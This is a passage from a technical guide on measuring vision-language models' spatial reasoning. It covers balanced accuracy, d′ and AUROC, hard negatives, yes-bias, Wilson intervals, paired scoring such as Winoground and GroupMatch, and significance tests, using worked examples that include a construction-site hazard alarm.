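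Accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal here because the test has as many positives as negatives. If only 5% of the images were positives and the model's two rates stayed the same, its accuracy would fall to 28.8%, while a program that always answered SAFE would score 95%. The model's balanced accuracy would still be 55.2%, and the program's would still be 50%.

### Why F1 can mislead

F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with sensitivity. Because InternVL3.5-8B always answered HAZARD, its precision was 50% and its sensitivity 100%. Its F1 was therefore 66.7%, higher than Qwen's 65.4%, even though it cleared no safe scenes.

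This happens because the F1 formula leaves out true negatives. If a share p of the images is positive, always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 2p ÷ (1 + p), which is 66.7% when p is one half and higher when positives are more common. An F1 score therefore means little without this baseline. Recalculating F1 with SAFE as the target answer reveals the problem, since Qwen scores 36.7% and InternVL3.5 scores zero.

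Published results also show that two models can have the same accuracy but make different errors. In *SpatialChain*, Sousa, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked nine models 895 yes-or-no spatial questions, 63% of which had the answer "yes". GLM-4.1-9B and InternVL3.5-4B each answered 728 correctly (81.3%). GLM was right on 80.4% of the "yes" questions and 83.0% of the "no" questions, while InternVL3.5-4B was right on 87.3% and 71.1%. GLM has the higher balanced accuracy (81.7% to 79.2%), but InternVL3.5-4B has the higher published F1 score (87.4% to 84.5%).

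Part of that F1 lead comes from leaving out 25 replies that the marking program could not classify. Counting them as errors lowers InternVL3.5-4B's F1 to 85.5%, still higher than GLM's. GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 78.4% on the same questions, less than one point above the 77.5% that always answering "yes" would get.

### Separating discrimination from bias

A model with a high false-alarm rate may be unable to tell near from far, or it may tell them apart to some extent but answer HAZARD too readily. The yes rate gives a first indication. Qwen answered HAZARD for 79.3% of the images when 50% were hazards. The 29.3-point difference is the number of false positives minus the number of false negatives, divided by the number of images. A difference of zero would mean only that the two kinds of error were equally common.

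Signal detection theory provides a more careful separation. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes it, an observer answers "yes" whenever the evidence passes a threshold. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the average evidence for positives and for negatives, in units of their spread. The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages:

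d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the sensitivity and F the false-alarm rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For Qwen, z(0.845) is 1.02 and z(0.741) is 0.65, which makes d′ about 0.37 and c about −0.83. A d′ of zero means no discrimination, and a negative c means a bias towards "yes". If the evidence follows two normal curves of equal width, the best threshold would give a balanced accuracy of 57% for a d′ of 0.37, 69% for a d′ of 1 and 84% for a d′ of 2.

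The formulas break down when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, used a standard correction: add 0.5 to the number of "yes" answers and 1 to the number of images before calculating each rate. With this correction, both of InternVL3.5's rates on Zhou's scenes become 355.5 ÷ 356, so d′ is zero and c is about −3.

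Rayeed and colleagues used d′ because accuracy can rank models differently. They showed 18 open models pairs of photographs and asked whether both showed the same individual animal. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a d′ of 0.655 and an accuracy of 55.9%, while Qwen3-VL-8B had a lower d′ of 0.492 but a higher accuracy of 57.2%. This is probably because Qwen2.5-VL-3B discriminated better but was more strongly biased towards one answer.

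When a model's probabilities are available, the tester can measure how well the model separates positives from negatives without relying on one threshold. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ordering. Zhou reports 0.681 for Qwen and 0.633 for InternVL3.5, whose written answers never changed.

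d′ and AUROC need not agree exactly. If the two sets of scores followed normal curves of equal width, a d′ of 0.37 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.60, not 0.681. Qwen's scores do not fit that assumption well, and the d′ calculated from its answers probably understates how well the scores separate the images. Reporting both measures avoids relying on the assumption.

The ROC curve also shows how a model would perform at other thresholds. In a run with lower-resolution images, Qwen initially had a sensitivity of 85.6% and a specificity of 21.7%. Raising the threshold until sensitivity fell to 77.5% increased specificity to only 35.5%. The best balanced accuracy at any threshold was 64.8%, so correcting the bias would have helped but would not have made the model reliable.

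### How the choice of negatives changes specificity

Specificity is an average over whatever negatives the test contains. Qwen gave false alarms on only 39 of the 355 scenes without a worker, or 11.0%. Adding these easy negatives changes the result considerably:

| | Hard negatives only | Hard and easy negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Negatives rejected | 92 of 355 | 408 of 710 |
| Specificity | 25.9% | 57.5% |
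| Balanced accuracy | 55.2% | 71.0% |

Zhou did not pool the results this way. The combination also mixes two ways of reading answers, since the 92 comes from probabilities and the 11.0% from generated text. Using generated text throughout gives a pooled specificity of about 56%. Specificity roughly doubles with either method, although the model has not changed. If only one negative in ten were hard, specificity would be about 83%.

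Balanced accuracy doesn't prevent this, because it corrects for unequal numbers of positives and negatives but not for an excess of easy negatives. *COCOLogic-V2* (Steinmann, Wüst and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the effect can be. Its ten rules for everyday photographs concern which objects are present and how many there are. One rule, for example, requires a chair or couch and no person. A near-boundary negative breaks the rule in one respect, such as a photograph of a chair with someone in the room. Most other negatives have little to do with the rule.

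One model used CLIP to recognise what was in each photograph and a small neural network to apply the rule. It had a balanced accuracy of 86.5% and accepted 92.2% of the positives, but it classified only 27.1% of the near-boundary negatives correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing. With perfect object labels in place of CLIP, the same kind of network reached 99.6% balanced accuracy and 94.3% on near-boundary negatives, so the task was solvable. These rules do not involve spatial relations, but in spatial tests too, many easy rejections can outweigh a few difficult ones in the overall score.

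The POPE test for absent objects provides another example, because its three versions differ only in how the builders chose the absent objects. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, published the accuracy and yes rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, on each version. Half the correct answers are "yes", so those two figures are enough to recover the underlying rates:

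sensitivity = yes rate + accuracy − 50%

false-alarm rate = yes rate − accuracy + 50%

| Absent objects | Accuracy | Yes rate | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.4% | 49.7% | 90% | 9% |
| Common in the collection | 88.0% | 52.1% | 90% | 14% |
| Usual companions of the objects shown | 82.2% | 57.9% | 90% | 26% |

The model recognised the objects in the images equally well each time. The fall in accuracy came entirely from the negatives. The false-alarm rate nearly tripled, while accuracy fell by only eight points.

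### What an alarm means when hazards are rare

Half of Zhou's test images are hazards, but on a working site most moments are safe. Precision depends strongly on this base rate, the share of scenes in which the relation really holds:

precision = (H × b) ÷ [H × b + F × (1 − b)]

Here b is the base rate, H is the sensitivity, and F is the false-alarm rate. Suppose 5% of 10,000 scenes are hazards and all the safe scenes also show a worker and an excavator. At Qwen's rates, the system would flag about 423 of the 500 hazards and 7,038 of the 9,500 safe scenes. Only 5.7% of its alarms would be correct, barely more than the 5% it would get if it flagged every scene. A SAFE answer would be a little more informative, because about 3% of the scenes it cleared would be hazards, compared with 5% of all scenes.

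Precision also depends on the mix of negatives. If no safe scene contained a worker, Qwen's false-alarm rate would be 11.0%, and about 29% of its alarms would be correct. To predict precision in use, a tester therefore needs to estimate how often the relation holds and how often both objects appear without it.

Zhou's unedited photographs are a more realistic test. The model flagged 65 of the 70 violations, which show a worker inside the operating radius, but correctly identified only 8 of the 70 compliant scenes. That is a sensitivity of 92.9%, a specificity of 11.4% and a balanced accuracy of 52.1%. The AUROC was 0.557, so changing the threshold would have helped little.

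Zhou took the 70 compliant scenes from a pool of 654, so violations made up about 10% of the photographs with both objects. If Qwen's false-alarm rate had been the same across all 654 as in the sample, it would have raised about 579 false alarms along with 65 correct ones. About 10% of its alarms would have been correct, almost the same share as if it had flagged every photograph. The collection may not resemble what a fixed camera records over a working day, but the calculation shows why a sensitivity of 92.9% does not by itself make an alarm useful. Zhou notes that frequent false alarms lead operators to disable warnings, and recommends reporting specificity on safe images that contain both objects.

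### How common the bias towards "yes" is

Many vision-language models accept false statements more readily than they reject true ones. Chan and colleagues measured this bias as the difference between how often a model answers "yes" and how often "yes" is correct. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" to 95% of Winoground items and 92% of SugarCrepe items, although only half the statements in each were true. Its accuracy on Winoground was 53.4%, which implies that it accepted about 99% of the true captions and 92% of the false ones.

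Newer models show the bias less strongly. In the SpatialChain test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 87.6% of the questions whose answer was "yes" and 66.6% of those whose answer was "no". GPT-5.4 scored 79.7% and 59.3%. GLM-4.1-9B and Qwen3-VL-4B did slightly better on "no" questions, so the bias is not universal even among models that reason before answering. Sousa and colleagues interpret a large gap between the two scores as a sign that a model relies on expectations from language. That is plausible, but a gap would also appear if the "no" questions were harder.

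A yes rate below 50% does not rule out a bias. In *RECAP*, Liu and colleagues tested three open models on What'sUp, where only one statement in four is true:

| Model | Yes rate on *Visual Spatial Reasoning* | Yes rate on What'sUp |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.3% | 44.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.5% | 83.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 79.3% | 75.7% |

Qwen3-VL-8B answered "yes" 44.5% of the time, almost 20 points above the share of images in which the relation was true, and nearly half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Across the two tests, its false-alarm rate was 22 to 27%, compared with 67 to 86% for the other two models.

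The wording of the prompt can also change the yes rate, so a published yes rate applies only to the prompt that produced it. When Liu and colleagues told Qwen3-VL-8B to check the relation in both directions and, where possible, through a third object, its yes rate rose to 67.6% on *Visual Spatial Reasoning* and 53.5% on What'sUp. *Represented but misread* (2026) similarly concluded that the criterion in text-only language models depends on both the model and the prompt.

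The bias can grow stronger as the task gets harder. In the animal study by Rayeed and colleagues, 17 of the 18 models had a negative criterion, and it became more negative on harder pairs. *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) reports an extreme case of the bias with pictures of visual illusions. The models were nearly perfect on genuine illusions but scored well below chance on copies altered to remove the illusion. The proposed cause, an imbalance in the training data, remains a hypothesis.

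Comparisons between kinds of model need particular care. Thube (2025), in *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*, reports that LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-chat accepted 78% and 75% of absurd statements about images, while the contrastive encoders CLIP and SigLIP accepted only 12% and 8%. But Thube had the first two models judge each statement alone, and took the encoders' answer to be whichever candidate caption scored higher. Because a forced choice hides any tendency to say "yes", the gap does not show that encoders are better at rejecting false statements.

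A model can also be biased toward answering "no". Steinmann and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 eight positive and 16 negative examples of each rule and asked it to classify new photographs. It got 80.5% of the near-boundary negatives right but only 65.9% of the positives. The surplus of negative examples may have encouraged it to answer "no". A low false-alarm rate should therefore be checked for bias, just as a high sensitivity should.

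### Margins of error and separate relations

Every rate from a limited set of images partly reflects which images the tester happened to collect. Zhou reports Wilson intervals, which give a range of plausible values for the underlying rate. For a share p of n images, the interval is

[p + k²/2n ± k√(p(1 − p)/n + k²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + k²/n)

where k is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Applied to the counts above, it gives:

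| Result | Count | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen flags a near worker | 300 of 355 | 84.5% | 80.4–87.9% |
| Qwen clears a distant worker | 92 of 355 | 25.9% | 21.6–30.7% |
| Qwen flags an unedited violation | 65 of 70 | 92.9% | 84.3–96.9% |
| Qwen clears an unedited compliant scene | 8 of 70 | 11.4% | 5.9–21.0% |
| InternVL3.5 clears a distant worker | 0 of 355 | 0% | 0–1.1% |

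The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), is unsuitable for extreme results. For the last row, it would give an interval of zero width, which would wrongly imply that 355 images are enough to prove the model could never recognize a safe scene as safe.

The intervals for Qwen's specificity on edited and unedited scenes do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The edited scenes may have inflated the model's specificity, perhaps because it failed to detect some of the pasted workers. Intervals account only for random sampling variation, not for wrong labels or for test images that differ from those the system will process in use.

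The formula also assumes that the images are independent. That is reasonable for Zhou's sensitivity and specificity, since each scene contributes one image to each rate. It is less reasonable when a test asks several questions about the same image, because one confusing image can cause several errors. Liu and colleagues handled this with a *clustered bootstrap*. They repeatedly drew random samples of whole images, or whole groups of related statements, and recalculated the scores each time. The spread of the recalculated scores gives the interval.

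A test that covers several relations should report the counts for each one, because an overall rate can hide large differences between them. In one analysis of What'sUp, Liu and colleagues set aside the answers in which a model was least confident and calculated the false-alarm rate on the rest. For InternVL3.5-8B, the rate was 57% for vertical relations, 94% for left and right, and 99% for depth.

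Sousa and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions about relations with fewer than 20 questions, and even 20 gives an imprecise estimate. If a model gets 15 of 20 right, the Wilson interval runs from 53% to 89%, a range that includes both near-guessing and good performance. Positives and negatives also need separate counts within each relation, so a test with 100 items for "behind" may have only 50 hard negatives for estimating the false-alarm rate.

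### A minimal report

Readers can use the following table to recalculate the main measures and apply them to a different base rate. It shows example results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Zhou's edited scenes, with 95% Wilson intervals in brackets.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Positives accepted | 300 of 355, 84.5% (80.4–87.9%) |
| Hard negatives rejected | 92 of 355, 25.9% (21.6–30.7%) |
| Easy negatives rejected, on a separate line | 316 of 355, 89.0% (85.3–91.9%), from generated text |
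| Unparseable replies for each kind of image | None for positives and hard negatives, because the probabilities always favour one answer |
| Balanced accuracy on positives and hard negatives | 55.2% |
| Yes rate, beside the true share of positives | 79.3%, beside 50% |
| Discrimination | d′ = 0.37, AUROC = 0.681 |
| Precision at a stated base rate | 5.7% if 5% of scenes are hazards and every safe scene contains both objects |
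| The same counts for each relation | One relation only: worker near excavator |

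## Counting by pairs and groups

Each of Zhou's 355 near images is paired with a far image that differs only in the worker's position. The rates calculated so far don't take this pairing into account. When counting by pairs, a model passes a pair only if it answers HAZARD for the near image and SAFE for the far one, so it has to change its answer when the worker moves. A model that always answers HAZARD gets half the images right but passes none of the pairs.

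### The four outcomes of a pair

These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Zhou's pairs:

| | Far worker: SAFE | Far worker: HAZARD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near worker: HAZARD | 47 both right | 253 both HAZARD | 300 |
| Near worker: SAFE | 45 both SAFE | 10 reversed | 55 |
| Total | 92 | 263 | 355 |

Pair accuracy is 47 ÷ 355, or 13.2%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 10.1% to 17.2%. InternVL3.5-8B answered HAZARD for both images in every pair, so its pair accuracy is zero.

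The single-image rates do not determine this figure. With 300 near images and 92 far images answered correctly, the number of fully correct pairs could be from 37 to 92. If the answers to the two images in a pair were independent, the expected number would be 0.845 × 0.259 × 355, or about 78. The actual number, 47, is close to the minimum.

The shortfall arises because the two images share a scene, and some scenes make the same answer more likely for both. When Qwen answered SAFE for the near worker, it also answered SAFE for the far one in 45 of 55 scenes (82%). When it answered HAZARD for the near worker, it answered SAFE for the far one in only 47 of 300 (16%). Almost half of its 92 correct SAFE answers therefore came from scenes where it also missed the real hazard. In some of these, it may have failed to notice the pasted worker. A general leaning towards HAZARD cannot explain the gap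 between 78 and 47, because the accuracy rates used to calculate the 78 already include it, so the leaning must vary from scene to scene.

This shared influence also reduces the number of reversed pairs. Independent answers would have produced about 41, but there were only 10. The number of correct pairs fell by the same amount, so the difference between correct and reversed pairs stays at 37 however dependent the answers are. That difference is 10.4% of all pairs, which equals sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate.

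A tester should therefore publish the number of reversed pairs alongside pair accuracy. Tossing a coin for each image gets about 25% of pairs right, which looks better than Qwen's 13.2%. But it also reverses about 25%, while Qwen gets almost five pairs right for every one it reverses.

### Which image scored higher

Pair accuracy depends on whether the model's answer changes. A more lenient measure counts the pairs in which the model gives the near image a higher probability of HAZARD than its partner. Qwen did so in 78.6% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. These include about 232 of the 298 pairs for which it gave the same answer twice. In those 232 pairs, the worker's move affected the probability, but not enough to change the answer.

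The 78.6% is also higher than the AUROC of 0.681, although both measures compare a near image with a far one. AUROC mostly compares images from different scenes, so an image of a far worker in an alarming scene can score higher than an image of a near worker in a calm one. Comparing within pairs removes these differences between scenes.

A site alarm receives one image at a time, with no partner image for comparison, so 13.2% is the better guide to how it would behave. The 78.6% is useful for working out what went wrong, because it shows that the model's probabilities contain some information about position.

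### Two meanings of consistency

Researchers also report the "consistency" of paired answers, but they define it differently. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency*, alter a question or its image so that the correct answer changes predictably. For example, mirroring a photograph turns "left" into "right". They call a model's two answers consistent if the second differs from the first in the expected way, even if both are wrong. A model that answers "left" for a cup on the right and "right" for the mirrored copy is therefore consistent.

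Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave consistent answers to 61.4% of these pairs, but both answers were right in only 24.1% of pairs, while 37.3% were consistent and wrong. One version of the training added a bonus for consistent answers, right or wrong, to the usual reward for correct ones. Consistency rose to 81.1%, but 42.7% of pairs were consistent and wrong. The full method gave the bonus only when both answers were correct. Consistency rose only to 75.9%, but both answers were right in 45.7% of pairs, compared with 38.4% when wrong answers could also earn the bonus. Testers who report consistency should therefore also report how many pairs were fully correct.

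*GUI-PRIMITIVES* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) uses the term "pair consistency" for pair accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only if both answers are right. In each pair, the model sees the same computer screenshot with two different instructions, such as to click on the icon to the left of a named button and then on the icon to its right. The benchmark has 497 pairs covering seven relations.

For nearly all the models and relations, pair accuracy was lower than the square of ordinary accuracy, which is the pair accuracy expected if the two answers were independent and both instructions were equally easy. Jahin and Parvez call this a sign of relational failure, because a model that gets "left of" right is then more likely to get "right of" wrong. They caution that other causes contribute.

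One difficulty is that the square is too high a benchmark when the two halves of a pair differ in difficulty. If a and b are the accuracies on the two halves, independent answers give

ab = [(a + b) ÷ 2]² − [(a − b) ÷ 2]²

Qwen's accuracy on the building-site pairs is 84.5% for near images and 25.9% for far images. The product of these is 21.9%, well below 30.5%, the square of its 55.2% average accuracy. A model's pair accuracy can therefore fall well below the square of its average accuracy even when its answers are independent. The screenshot models had a similar imbalance. When they clicked on one of the two candidate icons, they chose the correct one 97.2% of the time for "left of" and 71.7% for "right of".

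Clicks also landed on neither candidate for 60 to 92% of the instructions, depending on the relation. These misses lower pair accuracy but are weak evidence of whether the model understood "left" or "right". When a click landed on a candidate, the models clearly favoured the correct one for horizontal position, vertical position, proximity and order in a list. For containment and occlusion, they chose it only about 55% of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. In about half the pairs, the two instructions also differed in other wording, such as the verb. Pair accuracy is easiest to interpret when the model has to choose between two marked objects and only the relation changes.

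### Text, image and group scores

A group of two photographs and two captions allows four comparisons. Suppose an encoder gives these matching scores:

| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1 | a (true match) | b |
| Photograph 2 | c | d (true match) |

Thrush and colleagues defined three measures for Winoground using these four numbers:

- **Text score:** the model picks the right caption for each photograph, so a > b and d > c.
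- **Image score:** the model picks the right photograph for each caption, so a > c and d > b.
- **Group score:** all four inequalities hold.

A group scores 1 if it meets the condition and 0 otherwise, and the published score is the average over all groups. The group score was added because earlier work on a similar language test found that marking the two halves separately overstated ability.

The chance levels are the scores expected if a, b, c and d were random numbers. The text score requires two comparisons to hold. Each holds with probability 1/2, and they share no numbers, so both hold with probability 1/4. The same reasoning gives 1/4 for the image score.

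The chance level for the group score is 1/6, or 16.7%. The four inequalities together require the two true matches, a and d, to be the two highest of the four numbers, and each of the six possible pairs is equally likely to be the highest two. Multiplying four halves would give 1/16, which is too low because the comparisons share numbers. If a is greater than b, for instance, a is probably fairly high, so it is also more likely to be greater than c.

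People can take the test under the same rule. For Winoground, at least ten crowd workers judged whether each caption matched each photograph, seeing one combination at a time. Thrush and colleagues used the share who said "yes" as the matching score, which gave a human group score of 85.5%.

### Checking RocketScience's chance level

*Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* gives 17% as the chance level for every model it tests. That figure is correct for contrastive encoders, which produce four matching scores. Vision-language models instead answer four separate questions by choosing "1" or "2", so a model that guesses independently each time gets all four right with probability (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, or 6.25%.

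RocketScience has 241 groups, and four independent guesses per group would get about 15 of them right. GPT-4o's group score of 19%, obtained without step-by-step reasoning, corresponds to about 46 groups. That is three times the result of independent guessing, though it looks like guessing if the chance level is taken to be 17%. The choice of chance level also affects the measure of difficulty at release. With 6.25%, RocketScience's difficulty is 0.76 ÷ 0.9375 = 0.81, not 0.92.

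A model without spatial ability may have a fixed preference for one option or one caption instead of guessing independently. That gives a group score of zero, which could explain why Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 0% on RocketScience. A tester would need the model's individual answers to the four questions to tell whether it has such a preference or reliably gets relations backwards.

### GroupMatch and the dispute over group scores

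Many models score below 16.7% on tests like Winoground, which is odd if they have any ability at all. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argue that the group score is partly to blame. They propose *GroupMatch*, which asks only whether the correct way of pairing off photographs and captions has a higher total score than the incorrect way:

a + d > b + c

Suppose a is 0.30, b is 0.28, c is 0.36 and d is 0.35. The group score is zero, because photograph 2 scores higher with caption 1 than with its own caption. But the true matches, a and d, add up to 0.65 and the false ones, b and c, add up to 0.64, so the group passes GroupMatch.

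In this example, photograph 2 scores higher than photograph 1 with either caption, which is the kind of preference a wrong-caption control detects. If a model adds a constant to both scores for photograph 2, c and d rise equally, so the constant cancels when the two sums are compared. A caption's tendency to score highly with every photograph cancels in the same way. The remaining difference comes from the particular combination of photograph and caption, which is the part that depends on the relation.

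Two photographs and two captions can be paired in only two ways, so a random guess is right 50% of the time. For k photographs and k captions, the chance level is 1/k! under GroupMatch and (k − 1)! ÷ (2k − 1)! under the group score. With three of each, these are 1/6 and 1/60.

Changing the rule raises scores greatly. The table shows results on Winoground and two similar benchmarks: MMVP-VLM, which targets visual details that models tend to miss, and ColorSwap, which swaps colours between objects. For GPT-4.1, the score of each pair comes from the probabilities of the model's answers.

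| Benchmark and model | Group score | GroupMatch |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 16.7% | 50.0% |
| Winoground, CLIP-B16 | 7.3% | 60.0% |
| Winoground, SigLIP-B16 | 10.3% | 67.0% |
| Winoground, GPT-4.1 | 69.8% | 91.4% |
| MMVP-VLM, SigLIP-B16 | 23.0% | 81.5% |
| MMVP-VLM, GPT-4.1 | 68.2% | 88.5% |
| ColorSwap, SigLIP-B16 | 30.3% | 88.0% |
| ColorSwap, GPT-4.1 | 91.1% | 97.4% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the group score systematically underestimates ability. They add that a model can raise its group score to equal its GroupMatch result without using correct labels. For each group, the model chooses the pairing with the higher total, then trains on those pairings until all four comparisons agree with them.

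However, GroupMatch lets the model rely on a one-to-one match between the two photographs and the two captions, which it would rarely have in use. Someone searching for a cup on a table has only one caption, and none of the photographs may fit it. A site alarm has one image and no guarantee that a second image shows the opposite. In the example above, a system asked to caption photograph 2 would still choose the wrong caption.

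The extra training does not settle the matter either, because by Zhu and colleagues' own calculation it would raise the expected group score from 1/6 to 1/2 even for a model that produces random numbers. A large rise is therefore weak evidence of hidden ability, and the useful figure is how far GroupMatch exceeds 50%. By that measure, CLIP has some ability on Winoground. It matched 240 of the 400 groups, where guessing would give 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The effect is real but small, and it was not visible in the group score of 7.3%.

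Zhu and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 surpasses human performance, but they compare its GroupMatch score of 91.4% with a human group score of 85.5%. Any group that passes the group score also passes GroupMatch, which is more lenient, so people would score at least 85.5% on GroupMatch and probably more. On the group score, GPT-4.1 gets 69.8%, well below the human figure.

They also tested matching without telling the model which photographs and captions were in the same group. They used SigLIP-B16's scores to pair all 800 Winoground photographs one-to-one with all 800 captions, and 44.4% of the photographs received the right caption. This doesn't prove that the encoder can tell the two captions in a group apart, because an encoder that always found the right group from its objects and then guessed between the two captions would get 50%. The ColorSwap result is more convincing, with 88.0%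 of the photographs receiving the right caption even without the groups.

Another method trains the model repeatedly on the pairings it is most confident about, which raised SigLIP-B16 from 67.0% to 72.5% on Winoground. On What'sUp, where the model chooses among four captions for a single photograph, GroupMatch and the group score are identical, so a change of scoring rule cannot explain any gain. The training still raised scores there, by up to 85.7% relative to the original scores. Because it used the test's own images, the result shows how well a model can adapt to a test but doesn't show how well it would judge a new photograph.

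Both measures are worth reporting, each with its own chance level. The group score is closer to what happens when a system has to choose each caption or photograph separately. GroupMatch better shows whether an encoder's scores contain any information about the relation, much as the 78.6% does for Qwen.

### Finding one photograph among 21

An image search engine has to rank the correct photograph above many competitors at once, so Mostajabdaveh and Zhou ranked each correct photograph against its full set of 20 competitors, which show the same two kinds of object in the opposite arrangement. Their measure, conditional R@1 (recall at rank one), is the share of searches in which the correct photograph comes first.

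An encoder that ignores the relation can't distinguish the right photograph from the 20 competitors with the wrong arrangement, so its chance of ranking the right one first is 1/21, or 4.8%. The researchers left out searches with fewer than 20 competitors because the chance level would have been higher. The ten encoders ranked the right photograph first in 4.5 to 5.9% of 4,812 left-right searches and 3.6 to 7.3% of 1,110 above-below searches.

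Ranking the correct photograph above all 20 competitors is a stricter test than ranking it above one. After Mostajabdaveh and Zhou added their method for recovering object positions, the encoders ranked the correct photograph above a given left-right competitor 87.4% of the time on average, but ranked it first only 50.7% of the time. Multiplying the probabilities of 20 wins at 87.4% would give about 7%, which is far too low because the comparisons aren't independent. They all involve the same correct photograph, and one that scores high enough to beat most of its competitors will often beat them all.

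Restricting the candidates also makes the result easier to interpret. When the encoders searched all 118,287 photographs, they ranked the intended one first in only 0.3 to 1.4% of searches. That figure reflects how hard it is both to find the right objects and to tell left from right. When all 21 candidates contain both objects, only the difficulty of telling left from right remains.

### Margins of error for paired results

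The two images in a pair are not independent, so a tester who estimates a margin of error by resampling should draw whole pairs. Zhou did this for measures that compare the near and far images. A tester who trains a classifier on part of the test set must also keep both images of a pair on the same side of the split. Otherwise, the classifier may learn from the near image of a scene and succeed on the far one by recognising the scene.

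Pairs can also be related to one another. In the screenshot benchmark, the 142 instructions about containment used only four reference elements, such as a named panel. A model that fails to find one of these elements may fail on dozens of instructions. Jahin and Parvez therefore repeated the analysis by resampling whole screenshots and whole sets of instructions with the same reference element. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou resampled by photograph and by combination of object kinds, such as dog and sofa, and reported the wider interval. The resulting margins for comparisons between two photographs were up to 2.9 percentage points.

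Pairing usually makes comparisons more precise. Qwen answered HAZARD 10.4 percentage points more often for near workers than for far ones. If the near and far images came from unrelated scenes, the 95% interval for this difference would be about 4.5 to 16.3 points. Accounting for the pairs narrows it to 6.4 to 14.4 points, because differences between scenes no longer add to the uncertainty.

A tester can use *McNemar's test* to check whether such a difference could be due to chance. The test ignores pairs in which the answer stayed the same and compares the two kinds of change. If moving the worker had no effect, Qwen's 57 changed pairs should divide about evenly between correct and reversed. They actually divided 47 to 10, which would happen by chance less than one time in a million. The worker's position clearly affects Qwen's answers, but seldom enough to make both answers in a pair correct.

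The same test can compare two models, or one model under two conditions, by counting the items that only one of them gets right. Jahin and Parvez used it to compare Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy with the correct screenshot (22.0%) and with a blank one (6.5%). When they ran separate tests for seven relations, they applied *Holm's correction*, which requires stronger evidence from each test because running more tests makes a false positive more likely.

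McNemar's test cannot be used on InternVL3.5-8B's answers because none of them changed. The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* uses the underlying scores instead. The tester subtracts the far score from the near score for every pair, ranks the differences by size regardless of sign, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. If position had no effect, the positive and negative differences would have similar rank totals.

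For Qwen, Zhou obtained a p-value of 8.4 × 10⁻³⁴, so chance alone would almost never produce such a consistent shift. But the average shift in the probability of HAZARD was only 0.102. A tiny p-value shows that an effect exists, but the effect may still be too small to be useful. The test was also one-sided, looking only for a higher score when the worker is near, which is reasonable if the tester chooses the direction before seeing the results.

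### How many pairs to collect

Suppose a tester wants to check whether another model changes its answers when the worker moves, and expects results like Qwen's. For McNemar's test, the approximate number of pairs is

n = [1.96√D + 0.84√(D − δ²)]² ÷ δ²

D is the share of pairs in which the answer changes, and δ is the share of correct pairs minus the share of reversed ones. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 set the false-positive risk at 5% and the chance of detecting a real effect at 80%. For Qwen, D is 57 ÷ 355 = 0.161 and δ is 37 ÷ 355 = 0.104, so the test needs 114 pairs. With unrelated scenes, it would need about 236 near images and 236 far ones. At Zhou's editing success rate, which yielded 355 pairs from 652 scenes, 114 pairs would require about 210 scenes.

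A set of 114 pairs is enough to detect an effect but not to measure pair accuracy well. If 15 of the 114 pairs were correct, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 8% to 21%. Estimating a pair accuracy of about 13% to within three percentage points takes roughly 490 pairs.

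## Finding out why a model fails on hard negatives

When a model answers that a cup is on a table although the cup is on the floor, the answer alone doesn't show what went wrong. The model may have missed the cup and guessed. It may have found both objects but kept no usable record of how they are arranged. Or it may have such a record and still answer "yes" because cups and tables usually go together. Zhou treats these as three separate causes, which call for different tests and different remedies:

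| Cause | Test | What the cause predicts | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object | Ask whether each object is visible, and where | The model often fails to report one of the objects | Higher resolution or a better vision encoder |
| Missing relation | Move one object, and try to read the relation from the model's internal activity | The score does not follow the move, and the reading fails | Spatial training data or a separate geometric program |
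| Overridden relation | Compare the effect of adding an object with the effect of moving it | The score follows the move but stays on the "yes" side | A new threshold, or more influence for the relation |

A model may fail on hard negatives because it lacks spatial information or relies on co-occurrence, but failure alone proves neither. A general bias towards "yes", caution about danger or a wrong label can produce the same error. Several causes can also operate at once, and there may be others. For example, Liao and colleagues' front-back results suggest that a model can pick up a relation and apply it backwards.

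### Asking where the objects are

The simplest test needs no access to the model's internals. In *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science*, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini gave coordinates for a box around each object in the left-right photographs. The researchers checked only whether the boxes were in the correct left-to-right order, not how well they fitted the objects.

GPT-4o's boxes put the objects in the right order 96.1% of the time when the first-named object was on the left and 90.6% when it was on the right. The figures for o4-mini were 96.7% and 95.6%. If a group has one photograph of each kind and the errors are independent, a program that compared GPT-4o's boxes would get both right about 87% of the time. But GPT-4o's own group score on left-right questions was only 8% when it answered immediately and 44% when it reasoned first, while o4-mini's was 97%. The researchers conclude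 that the difficulty is inferring the relation, not locating the objects.

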